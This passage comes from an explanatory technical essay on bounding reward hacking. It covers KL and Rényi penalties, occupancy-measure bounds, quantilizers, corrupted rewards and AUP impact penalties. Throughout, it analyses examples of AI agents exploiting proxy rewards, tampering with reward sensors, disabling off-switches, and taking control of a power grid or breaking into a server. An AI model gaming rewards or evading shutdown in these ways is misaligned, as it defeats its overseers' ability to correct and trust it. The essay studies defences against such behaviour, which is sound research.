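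The result is much more serious if the harm itself is heavy-tailed, as the sizes of accidents and financial losses may well be. If f is damage instead of proxy reward, the same construction gives a policy that is almost identical to the base policy but has arbitrarily large expected damage, because it very occasionally causes an enormous accident. A small KL divergence is therefore not enough to show that a policy's expected harm is small.

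Kwa and colleagues also expect little benefit under a cap of ordinary size, though they argue for this with a toy model rather than a proof. In the model, an AI can adjust the quality of its answers, how often it exploits the reward model and how extreme those exploits are. Once the proxy reward is high, the AI can raise it further by making its exploits more extreme. To stay within the cap, it lowers the quality of its answers, because exploiting the reward model less often would reduce the proxy reward more.

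### What light tails guarantee

Kwa and colleagues prove that the true reward rises without limit as designers lower β if the true reward has no upper bound and the proxy reward is the true reward plus an independent, light-tailed error. Because the error is independent, exp((true reward + error)/β) splits into two factors, so the true reward is distributed just as if the optimizer were maximizing it directly under the same penalty. If the true reward and the error are both Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, the best policy within a KL limit of 10 nats raises the proxy by 6.3 points, of which 3.2 are true reward, so a stronger optimizer gives better answers in this case.

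This result depends heavily on the independence assumption. Kwa and colleagues describe a reward model that is exactly right about unusually good or bad answers but makes random errors on ordinary ones, those within one standard deviation of the average. True quality is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, and the errors have a standard deviation of 2. These errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality. But the very highest scores come almost entirely from ordinary answers with lucky errors, so as selection gets stronger, the average quality of the selected answers approaches 1 instead of rising indefinitely. Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, but either value supports their point.

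To find out which case describes real systems, Kwa and colleagues used two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one built on the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens. They also used Starling to score 16,000 short texts written by Llama 7B-chat. Pythia's scores on random tokens and Starling's scores on Llama's text looked approximately Gaussian, but Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous.

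Random sampling rarely produces extreme scores, so the researchers also ran an automated search for token sequences that Starling scores highly. The best sequence scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for Llama's own text, but Llama was extremely unlikely to write it. A policy that produced it 1% of the time and otherwise copied Llama would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from Llama and would raise average reward by only about 0.02. At the same KL divergence, a policy that gave only the best one or two in a million of Llama's ordinary answers would raise it far more.

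This is decent evidence that these two reward models were not heavy-tailed in any way that the search could exploit, but it is much weaker evidence about a stronger search. A sample of 16,000 texts is too small to measure scores that occur once in a million. Kwa and colleagues note that there are more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible token sequences, too many to search fully. A tail that looks light with today's search method may turn out to be heavy with a better one, even if the reward model and the KL limit stay the same.

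Light tails also do not explain why Gao and colleagues saw true reward fall as KL divergence grew. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that errors and true reward are not independent, so the features that fool a reward model also make answers worse. They also suggest that better optimization might reveal heavy tails in open reward models, or that the OpenAI reward models Gao and colleagues used might have had heavy-tailed errors.

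### Charging more for large density ratios

The Rényi divergence of order 2 is never smaller than the KL divergence. KL divergence averages the logarithm of the density ratio, while the Rényi divergence takes the logarithm of the average ratio, so a few huge ratios can dominate it. The same limit on the Rényi divergence therefore allows a much smaller increase in the probability of a one-in-a-million event.

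| Budget | Largest permitted probability, KL | Largest permitted probability, Rényi order 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 nats | 0.012 | 0.0003 |
| 1 nat | 0.095 | 0.0013 |
| 10 nats | 0.76 | 0.15 |
| 13.8 nats | nearly 1 | nearly 1 |

At 1 nat the Rényi budget permits a probability about 70 times lower, but at budgets near 13.8 nats neither offers any protection.

Zhang and colleagues use Rényi divergence to restore a bound on proxy reward for many heavy-tailed distributions. They assume that the probability of exceeding x falls at least as fast as exp(−x^θ), up to a scale, where a θ below 1 means heavy tails. They prove that a Rényi budget ε then keeps the average gain finite, with a limit that grows roughly as ε^(1/θ) for large budgets. With θ = 1/2, doubling a large budget allows about four times the gain. The bound also contains a constant that does not shrink as ε approaches zero, so it rules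 out unlimited gains but is imprecise at small budgets.

The 1/x³ example does not satisfy their assumption, but a simpler argument covers it. The χ² (chi-squared) divergence is the average density ratio under the new policy, minus 1. The average of any score can rise by at most the score's standard deviation times √χ², so the argument only requires that standard deviation to be finite. A Rényi budget of 1 nat corresponds to a χ² of 1.7, so the average score in the example could rise by at most 1.1, whereas a KL budget set no limit.

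Zhang and colleagues also find that best-of-n is less vulnerable to heavy tails than a policy trained under a KL limit, because under their assumption the highest of n scores grows only as a power of ln n. In their experiments with language models, higher-order Rényi penalties kept the proxy closer to the gold reward than KL penalties did. But they note that common open reward models look light-tailed on ordinary prompts, so they created heavy tails in one experiment and attacked the reward model in the other. The experiments support their account of what happens when tails are heavy, but don't show how often heavy tails occur in practice.

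### Limiting where the agent ends up

Laidlaw and colleagues bound the true reward directly by applying the χ² divergence to occupancy measures rather than to individual action choices. An agent's occupancy measure is the share of time it spends taking each action in each situation, with later steps counting for less.

Let r be the correlation between proxy and true reward over the situations and actions that the base policy produces. For any policy that does only things the base policy sometimes does,

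(gain in true reward)/σ ≥ (1/r) · [ (gain in proxy reward)/σ̂ − √((1 − r²) · χ²) ].

The gains are relative to the base policy, and σ and σ̂ are the standard deviations of the true and proxy rewards under it. The proof divides each reward by its standard deviation, then subtracts r times the true reward from the proxy. The remainder has variance 1 − r² under the base policy, so no policy can raise its average by more than √((1 − r²) · χ²). Any proxy gain beyond that must come from an increase in the true reward.

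Suppose the correlation is 0.8 and a policy has a χ² divergence of 1. If the policy raises the proxy by one standard deviation, the true reward must rise by at least (1 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.5 standard deviations. If it raises the proxy by 0.3 standard deviations, the bound allows the true reward to fall by 0.375. So at a fixed divergence, the guarantee improves as the optimizer finds more proxy reward.

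Laidlaw and colleagues turn the bound into a training objective, the proxy reward minus λ√χ², where λ = σ̂√(1 − r²). Any policy that beats the base policy on this objective also beats it on true reward, no matter how it was found or how far it is from the base policy. Unlike β, the penalty coefficient λ does not become unsafe as the search improves, because it depends only on the proxy, the true reward and the base policy.

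Designers need to know r, which depends on a true reward they cannot compute. They could estimate it from careful human ratings of the base policy's behaviour, but the sample will probably contain no one-in-a-million catastrophes, which can change r if they are bad enough. If designers believed r was 0.8 when it was 0.5, they would set λ to 0.6σ̂ instead of 0.87σ̂, and a policy could beat the base policy on the objective while doing worse on true reward. The guarantee can also be safe but useless. Laidlaw and colleagues construct cases in which a better policy exists but the bound never rises above zero.

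Laidlaw and colleagues use occupancy measures because small changes in each action can add up. In a simplified version of one of their proofs, an agent nearly always starts in a good state and can move at any step to a bad state, from which it cannot return. The episode has a 1% chance of ending at each step. The base policy moves to the bad state with probability 1% per step and spends half its time there. A policy that moves with probability 2% spends two thirds of its time there, although the KL divergence between the two policies is only 0.004 nats at each step in the good state. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that, for almost any way of penalizing the average divergence between action choices, there is an environment in which a policy does better than the base policy on the penalized objective but worse on true reward.

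The total KL over an episode is less misleading. In this example it is about 0.13 nats, and the entropy inequality still applies to it because the environment responds to both policies in the same way. Laidlaw and colleagues show that the action and occupancy divergences are the same for a chatbot that writes a single answer, but they expect the distinction to matter for language models trained over several turns or with tools.

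They tested the idea in four realistic settings. The first was the traffic simulator, with average speed as the proxy. In a simulated pandemic, the policy set the level of lockdown, and the proxy left out the political downsides of the policy's decisions. In a simulator of type 1 diabetes, the policy administered insulin, and the proxy gave more weight to the cost of insulin than to the patient's health. In RLHF, a small reward model was the proxy and a larger one stood in for the true reward. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, and higher numbers are better.

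| Setting | Base policy | No limit | KL on actions | χ² on occupancy | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.4 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.3 | −29.6 | −12.2 | −11.2 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| RLHF | 16.4 | 9.2 | 16.8 | 16.9 | not run |

Training on the proxy without a limit produced policies much worse than the base policy in every setting. The KL penalty on actions prevented this but gave almost no improvement in the pandemic and glucose settings, where long-run effects matter. In the glucose simulator, a policy could give nearly the same doses as the base policy and still push glucose levels far outside the healthy range. The occupancy penalty achieved most of the possible improvement in the glucose setting but little of it in the pandemic setting. In RLHF, the difference between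 χ² and KL was smaller than the variation between runs under KL. Laidlaw and colleagues did not train on the larger reward model because they found that enough optimization could exploit it too.

Each of these results uses the coefficient that gave its method the highest true reward, which a designer could not measure in practice. Laidlaw and colleagues report that χ² and occupancy penalties also worked over a wider range of coefficients, which matters more to a designer who has to fix a number in advance. But they did not vary the strength of the optimizer, so the experiments do not test whether one coefficient would keep working as the optimizer improved. The theorem covers the true χ² divergence, but in the three simulators the penalty relies on a second neural network that estimates how unusual each situation is. A stronger policy might find situations that the network wrongly treats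 as familiar.

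## Which guarantees hold however strong the optimizer is?

A KL budget can let a rare catastrophe become thousands of times more likely because KL divergence averages the logarithm of the density ratio. A stricter limit caps the ratio for every output. Jessica Taylor's *Quantilizers* (2016) proposed an agent that obeys such a cap and proved a bound on its expected harm.

### The theorem and its proof

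A quantilizer samples from the best fraction q of the base policy's actions, in proportion to their base probabilities. If the last action included would push the total probability above q, the quantilizer counts only enough of that action's probability to reach q.

Suppose the research assistant's base policy gives an answer with an invented citation 1% of the time, a careful answer 5% of the time and a passable answer 50% of the time, and the proxy ranks them in that order from highest to lowest. With q = 0.1, the quantilizer invents a citation 10% of the time, answers carefully 50% of the time and gives the passable answer 40% of the time, whereas a maximizer would invent a citation every time.

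Let c(a) be the harm that action a does, which may be any number that is zero or more. The theorem states that

E_Q[c] ≤ E_π₀[c] / q,

where Q is the quantilizer's policy. The proof takes two steps. Actions wholly inside the top fraction have probability π₀(a)/q, the action at the boundary has at most that, and all others have zero, so Q(a) ≤ π₀(a)/q for every action. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives the theorem.

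The proxy determines which actions become more likely, but not how much more likely they can become. Even a reward model written by an adversary could raise expected harm by at most a factor of 1/q.

For a similar reason, the bound doesn't depend on how strong the optimizer is. An optimizer of unlimited strength that maximizes the proxy reward while keeping every density ratio at or below 1/q would give the top-scoring action as much probability as the cap allows, then the next, until the probabilities add up to 1. That policy is the quantilizer. Weaker optimizers under the same cap score lower, but the same bound covers them.

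A policy that exceeds the cap for even one action loses the guarantee, because all the harm might lie in that action. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, points out that this affects some methods that mix imitation with optimization. If the actions form a continuum, an agent that always takes the action with the best weighted sum of imitation and optimization scores has an unbounded density ratio, and its losses are unbounded too.

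### Comparison with a KL budget

With q = 0.01, the density ratio between the quantilizer and the base policy never exceeds 100, so the KL divergence between them is at most ln 100 = 4.6 nats. The quantilizer can raise the probability of a one-in-a-million event to at most one in 10,000. A KL limit of 4.6 nats alone would allow a probability of about 0.38, which is 3,800 times as high.

When the proxy reward is Gaussian under the base policy, the cap lowers the achievable average score only slightly. The quantilizer raises the average by 2.67 standard deviations, compared with 3.03 for the best policy within a KL divergence of 4.6 nats from the base policy.

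The cap also works for heavy-tailed damage, where a KL budget sets no limit. If the probability that damage exceeds x is 1/x³, as in the earlier example, the average damage under the base policy is 1.5. The theorem caps the quantilizer's average damage at 150. The true worst case is about 7, the average damage of the most damaging 1% of outputs.

### What the base policy has to supply

The theorem helps little if the base policy is dangerous. MIRI suggests a base policy that weights actions by how likely a person is to take them. A person who wants to reduce cancer rates would almost never do it by spreading another fatal disease, so a quantilizer would rarely choose that plan even if it scored highly on the proxy. The same reasoning applies to an agent that builds an unrestricted maximizer to do its work. If the base policy does this in one session in 100 million, a quantilizer with q =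 0.01 does it in at most one in a million.

Imitating people can also be unsafe. A commenter on *When to use quantilization* points out that all the teachers might exploit the metric as far as they can. If the company's researchers pad their reports with papers they haven't read, a policy that imitates them will do the same, and selecting for citations will make it do so more often.

A uniform base policy, which gives every action the same probability, can be dangerous even though it may look neutral. If an agent has 1,000 plans and 990 of them keep it switched on, this policy keeps it on 99% of the time, and for most goals nearly all of the best 100 plans do too. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) analyses quantilizing from a uniform distribution as one of several decision rules.

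Better knowledge of the world changes only how the agent ranks its actions, so the factor of 1/q still holds. New tools, however, can change how much harm the base policy's own actions do. If the company lets the assistant publish web pages, it has to measure the base policy's harm again with that tool available. It also has to measure again if it replaces the base model.

### Rare harms and hidden benefits

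The theorem holds even if harm is unbounded, as long as the base policy's expected harm is finite. That expected harm is hard to estimate, though. An event with a one-in-a-billion probability and a harm of a billion points adds 1 point to the average, but a test of a million outputs has only a 0.1% chance of containing it. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 can raise the event's contribution to 100 points.

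The theorem also limits only harm, and a quantilizer can lose benefits that the proxy leaves out. Carey treats the true reward as the sum of the proxy reward and a hidden reward, and assumes that the average hidden reward of the human demonstrations is at least −k. If the hidden reward of an action can never exceed c, its average under the quantilizer is at least

−k/q − c · (1 − q)/q.

With k = 0.1 and q = 0.1, the quantilizer loses at most 1 point of hidden reward when c = 0, but may lose 10 points when c = 1.

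Hidden gains matter because they can offset hidden losses in the base policy's average. Suppose the researchers whom the base policy imitates usually skip a tedious check, which loses 1 point of hidden reward per answer. In one answer out of 1,000, a researcher notices a dangerous mistake, which gains 1,000 points. The average hidden reward is about zero, so the demonstrations look fine. A quantilizer whose proxy ignores such discoveries might stop making them and still skip the check. Larger rare gains could hide larger routine losses.

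Carey proves that if hidden rewards have no limit in either direction, only exact imitation of the demonstrations has any guarantee. If losses have a limit but gains don't, either imitation or full optimization has a better guarantee than a quantilizer. Quantilization is therefore best suited to proxies that may badly overrate an action but can't badly underrate one.

### Many choices in a row

Taylor's quantilizer theorem covers a single choice. If an agent quantilizes at each of T steps, the density ratios multiply, so a sequence of actions can become (1/q)^T times as likely as under the base distribution.

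Suppose an agent can break into a server only by issuing three particular commands in a row, and the base policy issues each at the right moment 1% of the time, so it succeeds once in a million sessions. Quantilizing each step with q = 0.1 could raise this to once in 1,000 sessions, and q = 0.01 could raise it to every session. Over 20 steps at q = 0.1, the probability could rise by a factor of up to 10²⁰, so the bound guarantees nothing.

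Designers can avoid this by quantilizing once over whole sessions, which means sampling complete sessions from the base policy, ranking them by proxy reward and choosing at random from the top fraction q. The factor then stays at 1/q however long the sessions are, but the agent can optimize far less. With q = 0.1, it gets at most 2.3 nats of optimization for the whole session, while step-by-step quantilizing allows up to 2.3 nats at every step.

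The factor also stays at 1/q if each step's harm depends only on that step's action and earlier choices don't affect later situations, because the total harm is then a sum of terms that each obey the bound. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilization from repeated games with a similar assumption to Markov decision processes, a standard model of choices made in sequence, and gives a polynomial-time algorithm for finding the policy. The server example violates the assumption because the third command does harm only after the first two.

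Copies of one agent that act at the same time raise the same problem. MIRI gives the example of a stock-trading agent that accidentally causes a market crash. Suppose that under the base policy, 1,000 copies each independently sell a stock on 5% of days, so about 50 sell on a typical day. If they all quantilize the same proxy with q = 0.1, each may sell on half of all days, so about 500 may sell on the same day. Each copy stays within its own cap, but the base policy would almost never produce 500 sales in a day.

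### Sampling and training

A designer can respect the cap without listing all possible actions by drawing n outputs from the base policy and picking one at random from the best m. The chance of picking any given draw is at most 1/m, so no output becomes more than n/m times as likely as under the base policy. Best-of-n is the case with m = 1, so best-of-100 has the same guarantee as a quantile of 0.01. Raising n to search harder loosens the guarantee.

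Generating 100 answers to every question takes a lot of compute, so a developer may prefer to train a network to imitate the selected answers. Ordinary training doesn't enforce the cap. If the network mistakenly gives 0.1% of its probability to outputs that the base policy produces one time in a million, those outputs become 1,000 times as likely, even if the designer chose q = 0.01, which should cap the increase at 100 times. A commenter on the newsletter of the research organisation Forethought calls how to train a quantilizer an open problem.

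Carey tested trained quantilizers on three computer games with deliberately flawed proxies. Each quantilizer learned from the human games that scored best on the proxy. For comparison, an imitator learned from all the human games, and a reinforcement learning agent maximized the proxy.

| Game | Human games | Proxy reward | True reward | Quantilizers compared with the imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
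| Mountain Car | 901 | distance to the right | reaching the finish quickly | somewhat worse |
| Hopper | 3,835 | leaning forward | staying up and moving forward | much better at q = 0.01, otherwise similar |
| Video Pinball | 380 | game score | game score without trapping the ball | somewhat worse |

The reinforcement learning agents exploited all three proxies. In Hopper the agent leaned forward until it fell over, and in Video Pinball it trapped the ball between two bumpers, where it could bounce indefinitely. The quantilizers earned more true reward than these agents in every game, but beat plain imitation in only one. In theory, quantilizers should do best in Video Pinball, the only game where hidden reward had an upper limit. Carey notes that the networks only approximated a quantilizer and learned from samples of the base distribution. Those samples were small, since the best 1% of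 380 games is about four. The experiments varied q but not the strength of the reinforcement learning agents.

### Random choice when some rewards are corrupt

In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues derived a different guarantee, which depends on an assumption about the proxy's errors. In their model, an agent moves between states and observes a reward from 0 to 1 in each, but some observed rewards are wrong. For example, a house robot might discover that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum reward.

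They first prove that no agent can do well if any kind of error is possible. They then assume that at most a fraction ε of states are corrupt, that the agent can reach any state and stay there, and that good states are common, meaning that for every δ, at most a fraction δ of states have a true reward below δ. Their agent visits every state, picks one at random from those with an observed reward of at least δ, and stays there.

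At least a fraction 1 − δ of all states pass the threshold, so the chance of picking a corrupt one is at most ε/(1 − δ). Any other state gives a true reward of at least δ. The average true reward is therefore at least δ · (1 − ε/(1 − δ)). This bound is largest at δ = 1 − √ε, where it equals (1 − √ε)². If 0.1% of states are corrupt, the agent's average true reward is at least about 0.94 out of a possible 1. Under the same conditions, an agent that maximizes observed reward may get almost nothing.

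The bound depends on which states the agent can reach, not on how well it searches. A robot that learns to tamper with its own sensors can enter more corrupt states, which may raise ε.

Randomness alone doesn't protect the agent. Everitt and colleagues describe a case in which many actions lead to a corrupt state and only one leads to a good state. An agent that picks actions at random, favoring high-valued ones, ends up in the corrupt state almost every time. Sampling from the best complete policies fails in the same way, because many policies may collect their reward from the same corrupt state. They therefore define a more general agent that chooses among policies whose rewards come from separate sets of states, but they call it impractical because of the data, memory and computation it would need.

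They also ran an experiment on a grid of 25 tiles. One corrupt tile had an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. There were one, two or four goal tiles, each with a true reward of 0.9, and empty tiles had 0.1. The table gives the average true reward over 100 runs. Q-learning is a standard reinforcement learning method, and softmax adds randomness to its choices.

| Agent | 1 goal tile | 2 goal tiles | 4 goal tiles |
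|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.009 | 0.031 | 0.009 |
| Softmax Q-learning | 0.035 | 0.074 | 0.111 |
| Quantilizing, δ = 0.2 | 0.378 | 0.594 | 0.738 |
| Quantilizing, δ = 0.5 | 0.133 | 0.621 | 0.666 |
| Quantilizing, δ = 0.8 | 0.049 | 0.504 | 0.765 |

The formula recommends δ = 0.8, which did best of the three thresholds with four goal tiles but worst with one. The grid with one goal tile violates the assumption that good states are common. Still, choosing the goal tile and the corrupt tile equally often would have earned about 0.45, so the agent apparently didn't sample evenly. The results also varied widely between runs because an agent that settles on the corrupt tile stays there, so a good average can include many runs that go badly.

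### Whether the bound only moves the question

Garrabrant's test is to ask what would happen if the system really did maximize its objective, and the density-ratio cap does well on it. The factor of 1/q holds even if the optimizer is perfect and the proxy is worthless. A critic can reply that the hard part is now the base policy. Cohen and colleagues distinguish the base policy from the people it imitates, which implies that the base policy may occasionally do things those people never would, and the quantilizer can multiply the probability of those things by 1/q.

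The critic is right that the company must now show that the base policy is safe, but this is easier in one respect. A single test of the base policy covers every proxy and optimizer that the company might later combine with it under the same cap, whereas a test of the finished agent covers only that agent. The base policy test does need more outputs. To keep catastrophes below one in 10,000 with q = 0.01, the company needs a base policy that causes fewer than one in a million. Showing this with 95% confidence takes about 3 million outputs without a catastrophe, compared with 30,000 for testing the finished agent directly. Both tests assume that reviewers recognise catastrophes and that the test prompts resemble real use.

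The more serious objection is that the cap also applies to success. If the base policy solves a problem one time in a billion, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 solves it at most one time in 10 million. Solving it reliably would require a q of about one in a billion, and at that setting a catastrophe that the base policy causes one time in a billion could become certain.

A quantilizer's safety therefore depends on what share of the base policy's highest-scoring outputs are good. Suppose the research assistant writes a correct proof of a theorem in one attempt out of 10,000, and a flawed proof that fools the checker in one out of 1,000. If the proxy scores both equally and above everything else, any quantilizer strict enough to produce only these outputs gives a flawed proof ten times out of eleven. Everitt and colleagues similarly conclude that the method's success depends on how the number of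 corrupt solutions compares with the number of good ones. Their boat-racing example is a favourable case. The exploit, circling in a lagoon to hit the same targets, scored only about 20% more than winning the race, so a quantilizer would probably have many winning policies to choose from.

According to one answer to the LessWrong question *Why don't quantilizers also cut off the upper end of the distribution?*, quantilizers are acceptable for modest tasks such as stacking blocks, where an action at the 99th percentile is good enough and the disasters lie above the 99.99th, but doubtful for harder tasks. Even in the modest case, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 would choose from the disastrous top 0.01% one time in 100. Removing that slice would help if designers knew where it began. According to another reply, the calculated best percentile can sometimes be quite sensitive to small mistakes about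 how the proxy's errors are distributed.

A company whose quantilizer is too weak for a task can lower q, but it then has to accept a larger multiple of the base policy's harm. Or it can look for a base policy that solves the task more often without causing more harm.

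## What happens to a fixed impact weight when the agent can foresee and do more?

Unlike a quantilizer, an agent with an impact weight doesn't need a safe base policy, but it has to calculate its own impact. The designers fix only λ, the weight on that impact. As the agent learns more about the world or gains new ways to act, the impact values that λ multiplies may change greatly.

### The AUP penalty term by term

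Attainable utility preservation starts from a set of auxiliary goals, which need have nothing to do with the task. In situation s, the agent's reward for action a is

r̂(s, a) − λ · Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅).

The first term is the ordinary proxy reward. The symbol ∅ means doing nothing for one step. Qᵢ(s, a) is the attainable utility of auxiliary goal i, which is the total reward the agent could collect for that goal if it took action a now and pursued only that goal afterwards, with later rewards counting for less. The numerator adds up how much the action changes these abilities. The denominator, the agent's total ability if it does nothing this step, keeps the penalty from depending on the units of the auxiliary rewards.

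Suppose the coding agent at the electricity provider has two auxiliary goals, running simulations and writing documentation, with attainable utilities of 6 and 4 if it does nothing. Deleting the simulator lowers the simulation utility to 1, so the penalty is 5/10 of λ. Stealing an administrator's password raises the two utilities to 8 and 7, so the penalty is again 5/10 of λ. AUP penalizes gains as well as losses because an agent that avoids being switched off gains ability, which a penalty on losses alone would miss.

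The auxiliary goals can even be random. Turner and colleagues found that five randomly generated goals were enough to stop an agent from pushing a crate into a corner where it would be stuck. Their explanation is that abilities are correlated, so an action that ruins the agent's ability to achieve one goal tends to do the same for many others, probably including the one the designers forgot to specify.

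### How the scaling weakens the penalty

The denominator, Q(s, ∅), grows with the agent's abilities. It is the value of idling for one step and then pursuing the goal as well as the agent can, not the value of never acting. A more capable agent can therefore expect more reward even when it idles.

Suppose an action raises attainable utility by 0.5. The penalty is 0.5λ if inaction is worth 1, but only about 0.056λ if inaction is worth 9. With λ = 1, an agent in the first case would refuse the action if it earned 0.3 points of proxy reward, while an agent in the second case would take it. The company would have to multiply λ by nine to make the second agent as cautious as the first.

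Dividing the penalty by the agent's current ability would make sense if only proportional gains mattered, but Turner argues that the last gains are more worrying. On a scale where 1 is the most the agent could ever achieve, it might get from 0.5 to 0.9 by being more useful to its designers and taking basic security precautions. Getting from 0.9 to 0.99 probably means taking power away from people. Under the original scaling, the penalty is 0.8λ for the first gain and 0.1λ for the second, so the more dangerous step gets one eighth of the penalty.

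### The off-switch test

Turner and colleagues tested AUP on small grid worlds. In one, the agent can reach its goal only if it disables an off-switch within the first two steps, so it should leave the switch alone and fail the task. In another, the agent earns its reward by rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt and should not put it back afterwards. In a third, it should not stop a pallet on its way to a person. They also tested variants of AUP that each change one design choice, as well as relative reachability, an earlier method that penalizes an agent for making possible future states harder to reach.

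| Agent | Compares its action with | Penalizes | Leaves off-switch alone | Leaves vase rescued | Lets pallet pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUP, nine steps ahead | doing nothing this step | any change | yes | yes | yes |
| AUP, one step ahead | doing nothing this step | any change | no | yes | yes |
| Starting-state AUP | the starting situation | any change | no | yes | no |
| Inaction AUP | never having acted | any change | yes | no | yes |
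| Decrease-only AUP | doing nothing this step | losses | no | yes | yes |
| Relative reachability | never having acted | losses | no | no | yes |

In the first two rows, better foresight made an unchanged λ safer. Both agents use a λ of 0.67 and the same learned attainable utilities, but the nine-step agent has a perfect model of the level and the one-step agent has none. If the one-step agent idles now, it can still disable the switch on the next step, so comparing disabling with idling gives only a small penalty. Turner and colleagues put that penalty at 1 point before scaling. Comparing disabling with actual shutdown would give 250 points at the discount rate they used.

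The one-step agent leaves the switch alone only when λ is above 1. Reaching the goal ends the level, which reduces every attainable utility to zero. The numerator then equals the denominator, so the penalty is exactly λ. Since the goal is worth 1 point, the agent stops pursuing it once λ exceeds 1. The threshold therefore depends on the size of the reward and gives little evidence about whether the penalty detects tampering with the switch.

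### Four repairs for a very capable agent

Turner later asked what a superhumanly capable agent would do with this reward, and revised the penalty in four steps.

The original penalty is easy to game. Suppose the only auxiliary goal is survival, which gives 1 point for every step the agent stays on. This is a good proxy for power, since an agent with more resources is harder to switch off. But a clever agent could build a machine that watches its behaviour and, if it starts to pursue survival, limits its chance of survival to what it was before. The agent could then gain any amount of power while its measured ability to survive stayed the same. Turner's fix is to use the agent's own proxy reward as the auxiliary goal. An agent gains power to earn more proxy reward, so it can't gain useful power without raising the quantity that the penalty measures.

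Because Q includes the reward for the current step, this change would penalize the agent just for doing its job. The second repair drops immediate reward and compares only what the agent could collect from the next step onwards. Evan Hubinger pointed out that this is safe only if an agent can safely collect as much proxy reward as possible in a single step.

The third repair, Turner's, changes the penalty's denominator to the disadvantage of inaction, which is how much more the agent could get by acting optimally now than by idling for one step. Suppose inaction is worth 9 and the best action 9.5. Taking the best action costs 0.056λ with the old denominator and about λ with the new one. If inaction is worth 1 and the best action 1.5, the new cost is also about λ, so the penalty no longer shrinks as the agent gets stronger.

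Finally, Turner stops penalizing decreases. A cautious agent will often pass up the most lucrative course, which lowers what it can collect later, and it shouldn't have to pay for that. The reward becomes

r̂(s, a) − λ · max( E[V(s′)] − E[V(s″)], 0 ) / ( V(s) − Q(s, ∅) ),

where V is the most proxy reward the agent could collect from a situation onwards, s′ is the situation that follows action a, and s″ is the one that follows inaction. If the denominator is zero, inaction is already optimal and the agent does nothing.

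On the off-switch test, the one-step agent with the repaired penalty disables the switch only when λ is 0.125 or less, compared with 1 or less before the repair. The repair therefore widens the safe range of λ. The penalty now applies to each step towards the goal, because each step raises what the agent can collect later. In a predictable world, the penalty for each step along the best route is almost exactly λ, so taking n steps to reach a goal worth 1 point is worthwhile only if λ is below 1/n. A threshold of 0.125 would fit a route of roughly eight steps.

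The same calculation reveals a weakness. The penalty for the best available step is about λ however large the gain, because the gain appears in both the numerator and the denominator. Suppose λ is 10 and the best step an agent knows would let it collect 5 more points in future. The penalty of about 10 exceeds the gain, so the agent stays put. If it then learns of a step that would let it collect 50 more points, the penalty for that step is also about 10, and the agent takes it. The penalty for the earlier 5-point step falls to about 1, because its gain is a tenth of the best available. The agent's reach therefore still affects whether the repaired penalty restrains it, since greater reach can bring larger gains. Turner leaves open whether the penalty produces mild behaviour in rich environments and suggests experiments to find out.

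### When a cheaper catastrophe comes within reach

Even with a good impact measure, designers must still choose λ, the weight on impact. *How Low Should Fruit Hang Before We Pick It?* (Turner, 2020) gives a condition for choosing it. Each plan has a utility (its proxy reward on a scale from 0 to 1) and a measured impact. The agent picks the plan with the highest utility minus λ times impact.

Suppose λ is 0.1 and the coding agent can either fix a fault in the scheduling software or take control of the whole grid. Later it finds a way to get the same control through a contractor's account, which changes fewer of the things the impact measure tracks.

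| Plan | Utility | Impact | Value at λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix the software | 0.6 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Take control openly | 1.0 | 10 | 0.0 |
| Take control through the contractor | 1.0 | 3 | 0.7 |

The useful plan wins easily until the agent discovers the third plan, the catastrophe, which then wins. In both cases the agent picks the best plan it knows, and λ, the proxy and the impact measure stay the same. Any catastrophe with a measured impact below 5 would have had the same effect.

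TurnTrout proves that a plan with higher utility and higher impact overtakes another when λ falls below the difference in utility divided by the difference in impact. The useful plan beats doing nothing when λ is below 0.6, and the open takeover beats the useful plan when λ is below 0.4/9, or 0.044, so any λ between 0.044 and 0.6 is both safe and useful. After the discovery, the lower limit rises to 0.4/2, or 0.2. Values between 0.2 and 0.6 are still safe and useful, but 0.1 is no longer safe. If the agent found a catastrophe with a measured impact of 1.6, no λ would be both safe and useful, because the catastrophe would beat doing nothing at a higher λ than the useful plan does.

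TurnTrout calls a set of plans α-buffered if λ can fall by a factor of at least 1 + α between the point where the agent first chooses a satisfactory plan and the point where it could first choose a catastrophic one. In the example, the factor is 13.5 before the discovery and 3 after it, so α drops from 12.5 to 2. The buffer is for designers who lower λ step by step, but it also measures the room around a fixed setting.

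Designers can't list every plan, so TurnTrout proves a condition that depends on only a few numbers. The ratio of the smallest impact of any catastrophe to the largest impact of a satisfactory plan, multiplied by the difference in utility between the best and worst satisfactory plans, must be at least 1 + α. If the impact ratio is 10 and the satisfactory plans span 0.3 of the utility scale, the product is 3. A sharper version subtracts 1 from the impact ratio and divides the utility difference by the distance from the worst satisfactory plan to the top of the scale. If the worst satisfactory plan has a utility of 0.4, this gives 9 · 0.3/0.6 = 4.5. With an impact ratio of 3, the two versions give 0.9 and 1, so neither guarantees any buffer.

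The theorem doesn't require the designers to know how much the proxy overrates a catastrophe, which is an advantage. But it does require a lower bound on the impact of every catastrophe, including those caused by plans nobody has thought of yet. As the agent becomes able to do more, the list of catastrophes it could choose can only grow, so the smallest impact on the list can only fall or stay the same. This is harmless if the designers' bound holds for all possible plans, but if it covers only the catastrophes they could imagine, a more capable agent may find one whose impact is below the bound. TurnTrout concedes that reasoning about the ratio will remain informal, but thinks the ratio is the right quantity to reason about.

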